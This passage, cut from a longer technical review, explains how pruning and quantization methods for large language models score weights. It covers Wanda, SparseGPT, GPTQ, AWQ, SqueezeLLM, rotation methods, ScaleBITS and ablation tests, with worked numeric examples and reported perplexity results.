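|---|---|---|---|---|
| First data set | 1 and 20 | 0.5 and 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second data set | 8 and 1 | 4.0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the first data set, deleting the weight 0.5 causes a squared error of 0.25, while deleting 0.1 causes an error of 4. On the second, deleting 0.5 causes an error of 16, while deleting 0.1 causes an error of 0.01. Someone who calibrates on the first data set and then uses the model on the second has therefore deleted the wrong weight.

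To prune a layer, Wanda runs the calibration text through it, records the norm of each input, and deletes the lowest-scoring share of the weights in each row, leaving the other weights unchanged. It then runs the text through the pruned layer to produce the inputs for the next one.

In the derivation, errors add up across rows, so deleting the lowest-scoring weights anywhere in the matrix should give a smaller predicted total error than deleting the lowest-scoring weights in each row. Yet Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within rows worked consistently better for language models, even with magnitude as the score. They did not see this in image classifiers. A possible explanation is that language models tolerate small changes in many outputs better than large changes in a few, even when the total error is the same.

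### SparseGPT

SparseGPT keeps the off-diagonal entries and uses the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon, with A in place of the Hessian of the loss. But each row soon has a different set of surviving weights, and each set would need its own inverse matrix, so the computing time would grow with the fourth power of the layer's width. Frantar and Alistarh reduce this to the third power by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights to the right of the current column to compensate. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses, and each inverse can be computed from the one before with little extra work.

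The procedure for one matrix is as follows:

1. Run the calibration text (128 passages of 2,048 tokens in the original experiments) up to this layer, compute A, add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable, and invert it.
2. Take the next 128 columns, score their weights by w_q² / [A⁻¹]_qq, and mark the lowest-scoring share for deletion. The inverse here covers only the weight's own column and those to its right.
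3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set each marked weight to zero and adjust the weights to its right in the same row to cancel as much of the error as possible. Unmarked weights in a column that has had its turn stay fixed from then on.
4. Move on to the next 128 columns, whose weights have changed in the meantime, and choose the next deletions from their new values.

Choosing deletions in groups of 128 columns is a compromise. Choosing them one column at a time would force the same sparsity on every column, although a few inputs matter far more than the rest. Choosing them all at the start would ignore the changes that compensation makes to the remaining weights. GPTQ, a quantization method, uses the same scheme of processing weights column by column.

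The fixed order can increase the output error. Suppose a row has the weights 1.0 and 0.8, each input has a squared norm of 1, and the off-diagonal entry of A is 0.9. If the 0.8 is in the last column, deleting it produces a squared output error of 0.64, because there is no weight to its right to adjust. If the columns swap places, the method can adjust the 1.0 to compensate, and the error falls to 0.12.

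The order of pruning matters most in layers whose large weights cluster in certain columns. In one attention matrix of LLaMA-2-7B, *ROSE* found that a single group of columns near the end caused the sharpest rise in error, and that pruning this group earlier gave a smaller final error. ROSE therefore uses Wanda scores to predict the error from pruning each column and group, prunes those with the highest predicted error first, and then restores the original column order. In a similar matrix at 70% sparsity, the error relative to the size of the output was 0.140 with Wanda, 0.088 with SparseGPT and 0.072 with ROSE. Reversing ROSE's order made the error larger than SparseGPT's. The effect on whole models was smaller. At 70% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B fell from 27.7 with SparseGPT to 26.4 with ROSE, but at 60% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B rose slightly, from 15.2 to 15.5.

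### Constant inputs and activation outliers

An input can have a large norm because it has nearly the same large value at every token. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues point out in *STADE* that a constant can replace such an input. If input j has mean μ and standard deviation σ, deleting w_j lowers the output by w_j μ on average, and adding w_j μ to the output's bias restores the average. The remaining mean squared error is w_j² σ² per token, so the score becomes |w_j| × σ. In the first data set above, if the second input never varied, deleting the weight of 0.1 and adjusting the bias would not change the output, although Wanda ranks that weight higher.

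The two scores agree when each input averages zero across tokens. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues expect this in layers that follow LayerNorm, which centres the activations of each token. But centring within a token doesn't make each input average zero across tokens, so the condition may fail there too. Pruning to the 2:4 pattern with their score instead of Wanda's lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 12.1 to 10.8, but raised that of Qwen3-4B from 30 to 133. Evidently, a score that is better for deleting a single weight can give much worse results when it is used to delete millions.

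In large language models, a few activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones, and Wanda raises the score of every weight that multiplies one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, argue that this protects many weights that don't matter. Their score uses the square root of the input's standard deviation, so an input that varies 100 times as much raises the scores only tenfold. They also lower the scores in columns whose weights vary widely. After pruning, they rescale the remaining weights to restore the original spread of each row and column.

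Damping outliers does not follow from the derivation, since the layer error grows with the square of the input. The case for it therefore depends on results, which are mixed. On LLaMA-3-8B at 50% sparsity, Wanda gave a perplexity of 9.86. Rescaling alone lowered it to 8.22, and the new score lowered it only slightly further, to 8.17. On the 70-billion-weight version, rescaling after Wanda raised perplexity from 5.80 to 6.83, but rescaling with the new score lowered it to 5.18.

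### From the layer's error to the model's

A layer-by-layer method assumes that small errors in each layer leave only a small error at the end of the model. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) tests this assumption. The researchers removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda, then reduced the error at the last transformer block by adjusting the remaining weights in progressively larger units. The paper reports perplexity averaged over three collections of text, and the original model scored 7.71.

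| Unit of reconstruction | Error at the last block | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 3.56 | 9.77 |
| One transformer block | 1.33 | 9.02 |
| One block, with targets from the original model | 0.51 | 8.83 |
| Overlapping pairs of blocks, with targets from the original model | 0.38 | 9.18 |

The first three rows support the assumption, although an 86% cut in error closed less than half the gap to the original model. In the last row, the error on the calibration text fell again but perplexity rose. The error on other text also rose, from 2.23 to 2.48, because the adjustments had begun to fit peculiarities of the calibration text. Adding calibration text that the model had generated itself reduced this overfitting.

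The third row is also relevant to the assumption that a layer's inputs stay as they were before pruning. SparseGPT and Wanda partly account for changed inputs, because they pass the calibration text through the layers they have already pruned. But they also compute the target WX from those changed inputs. Each layer is therefore fitted to the output its original weights would produce from the changed inputs, and the objective doesn't penalize the error carried over from earlier layers. Taking the targets from the original model instead cut the final error by more than half.

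Errors within a transformer block can also combine in ways that can't be seen by measuring each matrix separately. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares ways of adjusting LLaMA-3-8B after Wanda pruned it to the 2:4 pattern. Reconstructing each matrix separately gave a perplexity of 19.2, while reconstructing half a transformer block at a time gave 10.7. Another grouping that included a nonlinear function gave 12.1, which suggests that the main benefit comes from fitting the output after the nonlinearity. *S³* (2026) describes a solver with lower error than SparseGPT in nearly every matrix but higher error at the outputs of the later transformer blocks.

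Errors of the same size can have different effects depending on where in the model they occur. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one transformer block of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and tracked it through the rest of the model. They set the noise to 1% of the output's size to match the effect of pruning. Relative to the activations, noise added in early blocks mostly grew, while noise added in middle or late blocks shrank. When they made the noise 100 times smaller, it grew wherever they added it. Part of the shrinking may occur because the residual stream gets larger with depth, but that alone wouldn't explain why the smaller noise grew.

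Jing and colleagues then moved some of the pruning from blocks whose errors grow to blocks whose errors shrink. This lowered perplexity by about 7% on average at 70% sparsity, compared with two methods that already varied sparsity between layers. They tuned the strength of this correction on perplexity, which may account for some of the gain.

By contrast, when Frantar and Alistarh pruned two thirds of the layers in two very large models to the 2:4 pattern, accuracy was highest when they left the last third intact. The two findings are compatible if pruning causes larger initial errors in late layers, since the final damage depends on both the initial size of an error and how much it grows. The layer reconstruction error measures only the initial size.

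### Calibration inputs and inputs in use

Even a perfect reconstruction on the calibration data can fail if the model later receives different inputs, as in the example with two data sets. In *D2Prune*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call ignoring this difference the "constant activation assumption". They ran web text and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, through LLaMA-2-7B and found that the input norms in the tenth layer differed substantially. The full version of *D2Prune* compares three data sets across layers and reports that the shifts are roughly proportional to the activations.

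An exactly proportional shift would not change Wanda's ranking of weights, because if every input norm doubles, every score doubles too. The ranking changes only when some inputs shift more than others, as when the norms go from 1 and 20 to 8 and 1. Xiong and colleagues accept that proportionality can fail for individual inputs, but they base their correction on the proportional model and leave a finer one to future work. On LLaMA-3-8B, adding the correction to SparseGPT lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 13.7 at 60% sparsity and from 38.9 to 38.6 at 70%. The measurements are good evidence that inputs shift, but the modest gains are little help in estimating how many wrong deletions the shifts cause.

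### Scoring against the whole model's loss

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Local to Global*, argue for returning to an objective for the whole model. A layer's error counts every change in its output equally, whether or not the change affects the model's answer. Their method, GISP, scores attention heads and MLP neurons by weight times gradient, removes a few, and recomputes the scores. It repeats this 112 times for a 7-billion-weight model. The gradient can come from any loss. For multiple-choice questions, they use the difference between the loss on the right answer and the loss on the wrong ones, so that the scores reflect the model's ability to tell them apart.

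Wang and colleagues removed 40% of LLaMA-2-13B in several ways and measured average accuracy on seven commonsense tests. The local methods in the comparison were FLAP, which varies sparsity between layers, and a structured version of Wanda.

| Method | Calibrated on web text | Calibrated on task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structured Wanda | 58.2% | 59.1% |
| FLAP | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| GISP, ordinary loss | 55.5% | 61.7% |
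| GISP, multiple-choice loss | – | 63.3% |

With web text, the whole-model objective did worse than both local methods. It did better only with task examples, which helped it much more than they helped structured Wanda. Local methods can sometimes make good use of task data too, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they can't. In their tests on arithmetic word problems with 20% of Qwen3-8B removed, switching from web text to worked problems raised structured Wanda's accuracy from 25% to 86% and GISP's from 47% to 91%. GISP's advantage was larger with 30% removed, where it reached 80% with worked problems and structured Wanda reached only 16%.

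The whole-model objective also brings back the weaknesses of a Taylor expansion. When Wang and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-2-7B in one step, perplexity rose to 159, compared with 81 for structured Wanda. Pruning in 112 steps reduced it to 64. The full run took 126 minutes, while structured Wanda takes about two minutes per model. However, GISP's run produces a usable model at every step. GISP also needs more memory because it computes gradients.

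SparseLLM, another whole-model method, splits the global problem into linked subproblems. In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues at 70% sparsity, it beat SparseGPT on a model with 125 million weights but did slightly worse on LLaMA-2-7B, where its perplexity was 28.9 and SparseGPT's was 26.8. Approximately solving a broader objective therefore doesn't always give a better result.

The case for local objectives is that they need little compute and that compensation can reduce the error from pruning. SparseGPT can prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single GPU, without gradients from the rest of the network. In the attention matrix examined in ROSE, SparseGPT's compensation left an error 37% smaller than Wanda's at 70% sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh could remove half the weights of the largest models with almost no rise in perplexity, so at that scale and sparsity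 the errors in each layer did little harm to average prediction. The argument for a whole-model objective is strongest when an engineer wants to prune heavily for a particular task.

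## Derivations of quantization scores

Quantization methods, like pruning methods, are designed to preserve either the loss or the outputs of each layer. Deleting a large weight usually changes these a lot, but rounding one may not, because rounding moves a weight within the grid's range by at most half a step.

### Rounding error and removal error

Let Q(w) be the grid value that replaces a weight w. If the gradient is zero and the other weights stay fixed, rounding raises the loss by about

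½h(Q(w) − w)²

where h is the weight's curvature. On a grid with step 0.1, a weight of 0.7 lies exactly on a grid point, so rounding it costs nothing, whereas deleting it would cost ½h × 0.49. Even a super weight, a single weight whose removal destroys a language model's ability to produce text, loses nothing if it lies on the grid. Rounding is as harmful as deletion only for weights smaller than half a step, which become zero either way.

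Most weights fall at a more or less random point between two grid values. Their average squared rounding error is then Δ²/12, where Δ is the step between grid values, and the expected rise in loss from rounding one weight is hΔ²/24, where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. The formula doesn't include the weight's size, so among weights that share a grid, the expected rise in loss depends only on the curvature.

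Size still matters because the largest weight usually sets the step. A grid of 15 levels that covers −0.7 to 0.7 has a step of 0.1. If one weight in the group is 7.0, the grid must cover −7 to 7, and the step becomes 1.0. The 7.0 is represented exactly, but another weight of 0.34, which would have been rounded to 0.3, is now rounded to zero, and its squared error is 72 times larger. A score that considers each weight separately can't detect this harm, because the large weight increases the error in other weights.

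Weights like this are common. In *SqueezeLLM*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) plotted the weights of LLaMA-7B and found that at least 99% lay within about a tenth of their matrix's range. Engineers can reduce the rounding error by giving each group of, say, 128 weights its own step, or by storing the outliers separately at full precision.

### Compensating for rounding errors

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced shortly before SparseGPT, minimises the layer reconstruction error. It uses the same Hessian and formulas as SparseGPT, with the rounding error in place of the whole weight:

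score_q = (Q(w_q) − w_q)² / [H⁻¹]_qq

δ = −((w_q − Q(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) × H⁻¹e_q

The second formula gives the adjustment to the weights that are still unrounded. When inputs rise and fall together, this adjustment can give a smaller output error than rounding each weight to its nearest grid point. For example, suppose a row has the weights 0.34 and 0.24, the grid step is 0.1, each input has a squared norm of 1, and the off-diagonal entry for the two inputs is 0.9. Rounding each weight to its nearest grid point gives 0.3 and 0.2, with a squared output error of 0.0061. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 to the second, which becomes 0.276 and rounds to 0.3. The squared output error falls to 0.0009, even though the second weight is now 0.06 from its original value instead of 0.04.

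An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, used the score to choose which weight to round next, always taking the one that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that this was only slightly better than a fixed order, particularly in large layers. They suggest that it leaves the most difficult weights until the end, when few unrounded weights remain to compensate for them. A fixed order saves as much computation here as in SparseGPT, and GPTQ could round a model with 175 billion weights to three or four bits in about four hours on one GPU.

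Unlike a pruning method, GPTQ doesn't rank weights. Every weight gets the same number of bits, and the curvature only determines how the remaining weights compensate for rounding error. The order of rounding sometimes mattered, however. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) note in *AWQ* that GPTQ needed a special ordering of the columns to work on some models, including LLaMA-7B.

### Columns with large inputs

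In a layer's output, the rounding error of each weight is multiplied by an input. If the step is Δ, a weight in column j adds an expected squared error of

(Δ²/12) × ‖x_j‖²

where ‖x_j‖ is again the norm of input j. Columns with large inputs therefore need the most precision. This is Wanda's criterion without the weight, which has dropped out because deletion has become rounding.

Lin and colleagues tested this by rounding OPT models to three bits while keeping 1% of the columns at 16 bits. They chose the columns in three ways and measured perplexity.

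| Columns kept at 16 bits | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 1% at random | 109.4 | 24.2 | 42.0 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 98.6 | 22.4 | 49.0 |
| 1% with the largest inputs | 16.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| All | 14.6 | 10.9 | 10.1 |

Choosing columns by weight size was little better than choosing at random, and on the largest of the three models it was worse. Choosing them by input size removed most of the damage. Lin and colleagues suggest that large inputs carry more important features, but the formula doesn't depend on this assumption. A large input amplifies the rounding error whether or not the rest of the network makes much use of that input. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these columns need precision, but much weaker evidence about what they contribute to the model's behaviour.

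Storing some columns at 16 bits slows the computation, so AWQ protects them by scaling instead. It multiplies the weights in a column by a factor s and divides the matching input by s. Before rounding, this leaves the output unchanged because (ws)(x/s) = wx. With a step of 0.1 and s = 2, the weight 0.34 becomes 0.68, rounds to 0.7, and acts as 0.35 because the input is halved. In effect, the weight is rounded with a step of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

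Increasing the factor eventually does more harm than good. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, a factor of 4 turns 0.34 into 1.36 and increases the step to 0.19. The effective step for the scaled weight is then 0.19/4, or about 0.05, which is no finer than with a factor of 2, while the step for every other weight in the group nearly doubles. When Lin and colleagues scaled the 1% of columns with the largest inputs in OPT-6.7B, perplexity fell from 23.5 to 11.9 with a factor of 2 but only to 12.4 with a factor of 4.

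The full AWQ method scales every column by its average input size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and picks the power that gives the smallest layer error. In *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, Xu (2026) derives a best power between 1/2 and 2/3 under simplifying assumptions. But Xu reports that AWQ's searches pick values between 0.25 and 0.5, which overlap the predicted range only at 0.5. The derivation is better at explaining why an intermediate power works best than at predicting its value.

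### Squared gradients

Kim and colleagues wanted to preserve the final loss instead of each layer's output. Their derivation makes the same approximations as Fisher Pruning, so the quantity to minimise is

Σ_i F_i (w_i − Q(w_i))², where F_i is the average of g_i²

F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix.

SqueezeLLM uses F_i to place its grid values, which are unevenly spaced and can lie anywhere along the line. At three bits, there are eight of them. A clustering algorithm assigns each weight to its nearest grid value, then moves each grid value to the average of its assigned weights, with each weight counted in proportion to F_i. Suppose the weights 0.30 and 0.40 share a grid value. If they count equally, the grid value is 0.35. If 0.40 has nine times the squared gradient, the grid value moves to 0.39, so the more sensitive weight has an error of 0.01 and the other has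 an error of 0.09.

At three bits, this reduced LLaMA-7B's perplexity on web text from 28.3, with an even grid, to 7.75. Storing the outliers and the most sensitive weights separately, 0.45% of all weights, reduced it further to 7.58. The first comparison changes both the shape of the grid and the weighting, so it doesn't measure how much the squared gradients contributed.

Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, use the squared gradient alone as a score, reasoning that rounding changes all weights by similar amounts. Among 4,096 weights sampled from one matrix of LLaMA-2-7B, 99% scored below 0.1, while a few scored between 5 and 30. Cui and Wang call the high-scoring weights "cherry" parameters and find similar patterns in several other models. The scores are estimates from gradients, not measured changes in loss.

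They also argue that a good score should clearly separate the important weights from the rest. Their test divides the average score of the top 1% of weights by the highest score among the other 99%, and squared gradients give a larger ratio than weight or activation size does. This ratio is a poor test of accuracy because squaring any score increases it without changing the ranking. For example, a ratio of 3 becomes at least 9. In their comparison, the gradients are squared but the weight and activation sizes are not.

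Their method, CherryQ, averages the scores in each column and keeps the top 1/256 of columns, rather than individual weights, at 16 bits. It trains the model further while the other weights are rounded. On LLaMA-2-7B at three bits, this gave a perplexity of 7.39 on web text, compared with 9.25 for the same training without protected columns and 6.97 for the original model. This better-controlled comparison shows that protecting a few columns helps even when the other weights can adapt.

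The choice of columns depends partly on the calibration data. For LLaMA-2-7B, the sets of protected weights overlapped by 84% when two samples came from the same collection of text and by 68% when they came from different collections. Both figures are far above the 0.4% expected by chance, but nearly a third of the selection changed between collections. Cui and Wang nonetheless conclude that the important weights are inherently independent of the data.

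### Activation outliers

Rounding the activations as well as the weights allows faster arithmetic, but a large activation increases the rounding step for every activation on the same grid, just as a large weight does for other weights. With 127 levels on each side of zero and a largest activation of 60, the step is about 0.47, so an activation of 0.2 rounds to zero.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that this problem grew with the size of the model. Ordinary 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 14.4 to 15.1 in a model with 2.7 billion weights, and from 12.5 to 19.1 in one with 13 billion. The cause was a small proportion of activations that were very large. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, one text of about 2,000 tokens produced some 150,000 of these, all in six channels of the vectors that pass between layers.

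When Dettmers and colleagues set these channels to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they removed the same number of random channels. In this case, the channels that interfered with rounding were also essential to the model. But a weight isn't necessarily essential because it multiplies one of these channels, and Yu, Wang and colleagues' objection to Wanda was about those individual weights.

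LLM.int8() processes any channel that contains an activation of magnitude 6 or more separately in 16 bits, together with the weights that multiply it. More than 99.9% of the values are still processed in 8 bits. On the 13-billion-weight model, this brought perplexity back to 12.45, the same as without rounding.

SmoothQuant, also from 2022, keeps everything at eight bits and moves some of the difficulty from the activations to the weights. It uses the same identity as AWQ, multiplying weights by s and dividing inputs by s. In Xu's summary, the factor for column j is

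s_j = (max |x_j|)^γ / (max |w_j|)^(1−γ)

With γ = ½, an input that reaches 64 and a column of weights that reaches 0.25 give a factor of 16. Dividing the input by 16 and multiplying the weights by 16 brings both maximums to 4. AWQ enlarges a column so that its weights are rounded more finely, while SmoothQuant enlarges it so that its inputs are easier to round. A column's scaling factor therefore depends on both the network and which numbers the engineer plans to round.

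### Rotations

Scaling changes the size of each channel but keeps the channels separate. Rotation methods, such as QuIP (2023) and QuaRot (2024), mix them. If U is an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, then

Wx = (WU)(Uᵀx)

so a layer can store WU and receive Uᵀx without any change in its output. A common choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude and differ only in sign.

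A row with the weights 7.0, 0.34, −0.2 and 0.4 has a step of 1.0 on a 15-level grid. The three small weights round to zero, and the total squared error is 0.32. Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix turns the row into 3.77, 3.03, 3.57 and 3.63, which reduces the step to 0.54 and the squared error to 0.10. Because rotation preserves lengths, rotating the row back doesn't change the size of the error.

The example also shows that importance depends on the coordinates. If the four inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the error from deleting a weight is proportional to the weight's square. The original and rotated rows compute the same function, but in the original row the weight 7.0 accounts for 99% of the total error, while in the rotated row the largest weight accounts for 29% and the smallest for 19%. When one weight seems to matter far more than the others, the choice of coordinates may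 be part of the reason.

Rotation can also do the opposite and turn four equal weights of 3.5 into 7, 0, 0 and 0. To make this unlikely, methods first flip the signs of the coordinates at random. Li, Davletshin and colleagues (2026) explain in *HADVQ* that each rotated weight is then a sum of many terms with random signs, so the rotated weights are approximately normally distributed, with few extreme values. Xu shows that randomly rotating a layer's inputs similarly moves all their sensitivities close to the average. The total stays the same, so the layer as a whole is no less sensitive.

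The choice of coordinates is less arbitrary for an MLP's neurons than for the residual stream. A rotation applied before the MLP's nonlinear function generally can't be undone afterwards, because the function acts on each neuron separately. The matrices that connect the residual stream to the layers, however, can absorb a rotation of the stream. It is therefore safer to claim that a particular neuron matters than that a particular channel of the residual stream does.

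A rotation also evens out only the coordinates it mixes. Li, Davletshin and colleagues rotate each column of weights separately, which doesn't mix the input channels, and they still keep 1% of those channels at 16 bits. They rank channels by the squared input size times the squared norm of the column. The score includes the norm because their method stores the length and direction of small blocks of weights, and the same error in direction causes a larger error in a longer block.

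### Tokens with large gradients

GPTQ and AWQ treat all calibration tokens equally, although an error at one token may affect the loss much more than an error at another. Xu's alternative score for input channel j is

average over tokens t of ‖g_t‖² × x_tj²

where g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at token t. If the gradients are equally large at every token, this ranks channels by input size, as AWQ does. Otherwise, the ranking can reverse. Suppose channel A has an input of 10 at a token with a squared gradient of 0.01, and channel B has an input of 2 at a token with a squared gradient of 1. Both are zero elsewhere. By squared input, A scores 25 times higher than B. With the gradients included, B scores four times higher than A. Xu suggests that the first token of a text and punctuation marks often resemble the first case, with huge activations and little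 effect on the loss.

To see how much this could matter, Xu simulated a layer with 96 inputs and 96 outputs on 512 artificial tokens. Half the channels were more active at tokens with large gradients and half at tokens with small ones. When all gradients were equally large, input size ranked the channels almost perfectly. When gradient sizes were most uneven, the rank correlation between input size and true sensitivity fell to 0.57, and input size identified only 38.9% of the most sensitive tenth of channels. The gradient-weighted score identified at least 99.4%.

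The 99.4% is not very informative. Xu defined the true sensitivity with almost the same formula as the gradient-weighted score, adding only a random curvature matrix, so the score was almost certain to do well. The drop to 38.9% is more useful because it indicates how badly input size can do when gradients vary enough. At the most uneven setting, a token one standard deviation above the median counts about 55 times as much as the median token. The simulation gives no evidence about whether real models are this uneven, or whether their channels divide so neatly between the two kinds of token.

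Evidence from real models is encouraging but less clean. GuidedQuant, a 2025 successor to GPTQ, weights tokens in a similar way. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REAL-Q*, describe it, the method divides a layer's outputs into groups and computes a separate Hessian for each:

H_group = Σ_t s_t × x_t x_tᵀ

Here s_t is the squared size of the gradient at token t, counting only the outputs in that group. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares GPTQ and GuidedQuant on LLaMA-2-7B. At about three bits, perplexity was 5.67 with GPTQ and 5.57 with GuidedQuant. At about two bits, it was 16.7 with GPTQ and 8.8 with GuidedQuant. GuidedQuant also uses an uneven grid, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

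### Sensitivity changes during rounding

Most scores are computed from the original model, before any rounding. Li, Chou and colleagues argue that these scores become misleading at very low precision, because the harm from rounding one weight depends on how the others have already been rounded.

As in pruning, changing one weight creates a gradient on the weights that interact with it. If two weights each have a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9, rounding the first up by 0.04 while the second is unchanged raises the loss by 0.0008. If the second has already moved down by 0.05, the same rounding lowers the loss by 0.0010.

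ScaleBITS therefore measures gradients in the rounded model. Its score for the weight in row i and column j is

|g_i| × |x_j| × |ΔW_ij|

where g_i is the gradient for output i, x_j is input j, and ΔW_ij is the change in the weight. Because two of the factors belong to a whole row or column, sensitive weights cluster in both. A score that uses only the inputs detects the columns but misses the rows.

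To test the score, Li, Chou and colleagues rounded Gemma2-9B, a Google language model, to three bits. They then restored one layer at a time to 16 bits and measured the change in loss. Gradients from the rounded model ranked the layers correctly but overestimated the effects. Gradients from the original model gave no useful ranking, and neither did two second-order scores, one based on squared gradients and the other on the layer Hessian. Results for the new score were similar on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

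The older scores were at some disadvantage in this test because they estimate the harm from rounding part of an otherwise intact model, while the test measured the benefit of restoring precision to part of a rounded one. But an engineer with a few extra bits to assign needs to estimate that benefit. In a separate test on individual weights, Li, Chou and colleagues kept 1% of the weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to three bits. Selecting the 1% with first-order gradients from the rounded model gave the lowest perplexity.

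The complete method divides each matrix into blocks of 64 by 128 weights and starts with the same number of bits for every weight. It repeatedly adds a bit to the most sensitive blocks and removes one from the least sensitive, recomputes the scores, and rejects any change that raises the loss. At an average of 2.1 bits, LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 11.8, compared with 340 for GPTQ and about 31 for GuidedQuant at 2.0 bits. The original model's perplexity was 5.5. Much of this gain could come simply from varying the number of bits, which the other two methods don't do. In a more specific test on Gemma2-9B, updating the gradients gave better results than reusing those from the first step.

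Zhang and colleagues make a related argument about GPTQ and its successors, which compute a Hessian once per layer and keep it fixed while they round the columns. This is harmless for GPTQ's objective, the layer error, because its Hessian depends only on the inputs, but the curvature of the loss can change as rounding proceeds. Their method, REAL-Q, therefore adjusts the remaining weights with a fresh gradient after every 128 columns. At four bits, it brought the predictions of all seven tested models closer to those of the original models than earlier methods did, and on Qwen3-1.7B it cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 49% compared with GuidedQuant. REAL-Q also minimises a different error, so the fresh gradients explain only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues' proof that errors build up under a fixed Hessian assumes that the true Hessian drifts steadily, so it can't establish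 that such a drift occurs.

### When magnitude works better

Lin and colleagues found magnitude almost useless for choosing which columns to protect. But in *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales*, Abdalla, Hussein and colleagues (2026) found that magnitude worked better for choosing individual weights than w² / [H⁻¹]_jj, the score SparseGPT uses for pruning. Their method gives a small share of "salient" weights two or four bits each and stores only the signs of the rest, plus a value shared by each group. Choosing the salient weights by magnitude gave lower perplexity on OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and DeepSeek-7B with three text datasets.

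The design of the grid is a likely explanation. Suppose the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0 share a single magnitude. The best shared value is their average, 0.9, and the total squared error is 5.9. If the 3.0 is stored separately, the best shared value for the other three is 0.2, and their total squared error is only 0.02. When all four share a value, the largest weight therefore has by far the largest rounding error and causes most of the error in the other three. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, however, each group of 128 weights had a grid with several levels, so large weights were rounded nearly as accurately as small ones.

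Abdalla and colleagues' method sorts the ordinary weights into groups by magnitude, which reduces the problem but leaves a wide range of magnitudes in the top group. Their figure of about 1.03 bits per weight excludes a table, kept in the computer's main memory, that takes up to four bits per weight to record each weight's group. Their results are therefore not a fair guide to what one bit per weight can achieve, although the comparison between the two scores used the same storage for both.

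They add that Hessian scores do work when a method divides the matrix into many small blocks, each with its own scale. This fits the same explanation, since the harm from rounding a weight is roughly its sensitivity times its squared rounding error. Small blocks make the rounding errors more equal, so differences in sensitivity determine the ranking. Large groups with few levels make the errors very unequal, so magnitude predicts the harm because it predicts the error. The Hessian score they tested was also designed for deleting weights, so it contains the squared weight instead of the squared rounding error.

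Xu's simulation and the ScaleBITS experiments both indicate that input size alone is an incomplete measure of the other factor, sensitivity. Xu's evidence is only simulated, while the ScaleBITS experiments and both experiments on magnitude used real models. Researchers could test whether the findings are consistent by varying the number of bits and the group size in one real model, protecting the same number of weights at each setting. They would compare choosing those weights by magnitude, by gradient-weighted sensitivity, and by sensitivity times the actual squared rounding error, with the gradients measured in the rounded model. If the explanation is right, magnitude should beat sensitivity only where rounding errors are very unequal, and the product should do well at every setting.

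## Ablation experiments that check scores against the true effect

A pruning score predicts an ablation effect, so researchers can check it directly. They remove one weight, neuron or layer at a time, record the change in loss or accuracy on a fixed set of inputs, and compare these changes with the scores.

In a network with a few thousand parts, researchers can ablate each one and compute the rank correlation between scores and effects. A language model has too many weights for that, so they remove the few that score highest and compare the damage with that from removing the same number at random or by another score. This tests only the top of the ranking, not the low-scoring weights that pruning methods delete.

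### Removing every filter of an image classifier

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, ablated every filter in several image classifiers. A filter is a small set of weights that slides over the image and marks where some pattern occurs. One of their networks, VGG-16, has 4,224 filters. After fine-tuning it to tell 200 species of birds apart, they removed each filter in turn and ranked the filters by the absolute change in loss. They then compared this ranking with those from several cheap criteria, including their own, which multiplies a filter's activation by its gradient. These are the rank correlations within layers:

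| Criterion | VGG-16, birds | VGG-16, flowers | AlexNet, birds | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Activation times gradient ranks first or ties for first in every column, but the order of the other criteria varies. Magnitude ranks last for all three fine-tuned networks but nearly ties for first on ImageNet. This may be because the fine-tuned networks were originally trained on a different task, and brief fine-tuning changes the sizes of weights only slightly. Magnitude would then still reflect what mattered for the old task.

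The best criterion, the product of activation and gradient, ordered the filters within a layer fairly well, but its raw scores were almost useless for deciding how much to prune from each layer. On the bird network, their correlation with the true effect across all layers was only 0.14, because the typical size of the scores varied with depth. When Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the norm of all the scores in its layer, the correlation rose to 0.73.

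### A single weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one particular weight from Llama-7B leaves it unable to write. To find such weights, they look for unusually large activations. Output j of an MLP's down-projection is a sum over the neurons k:

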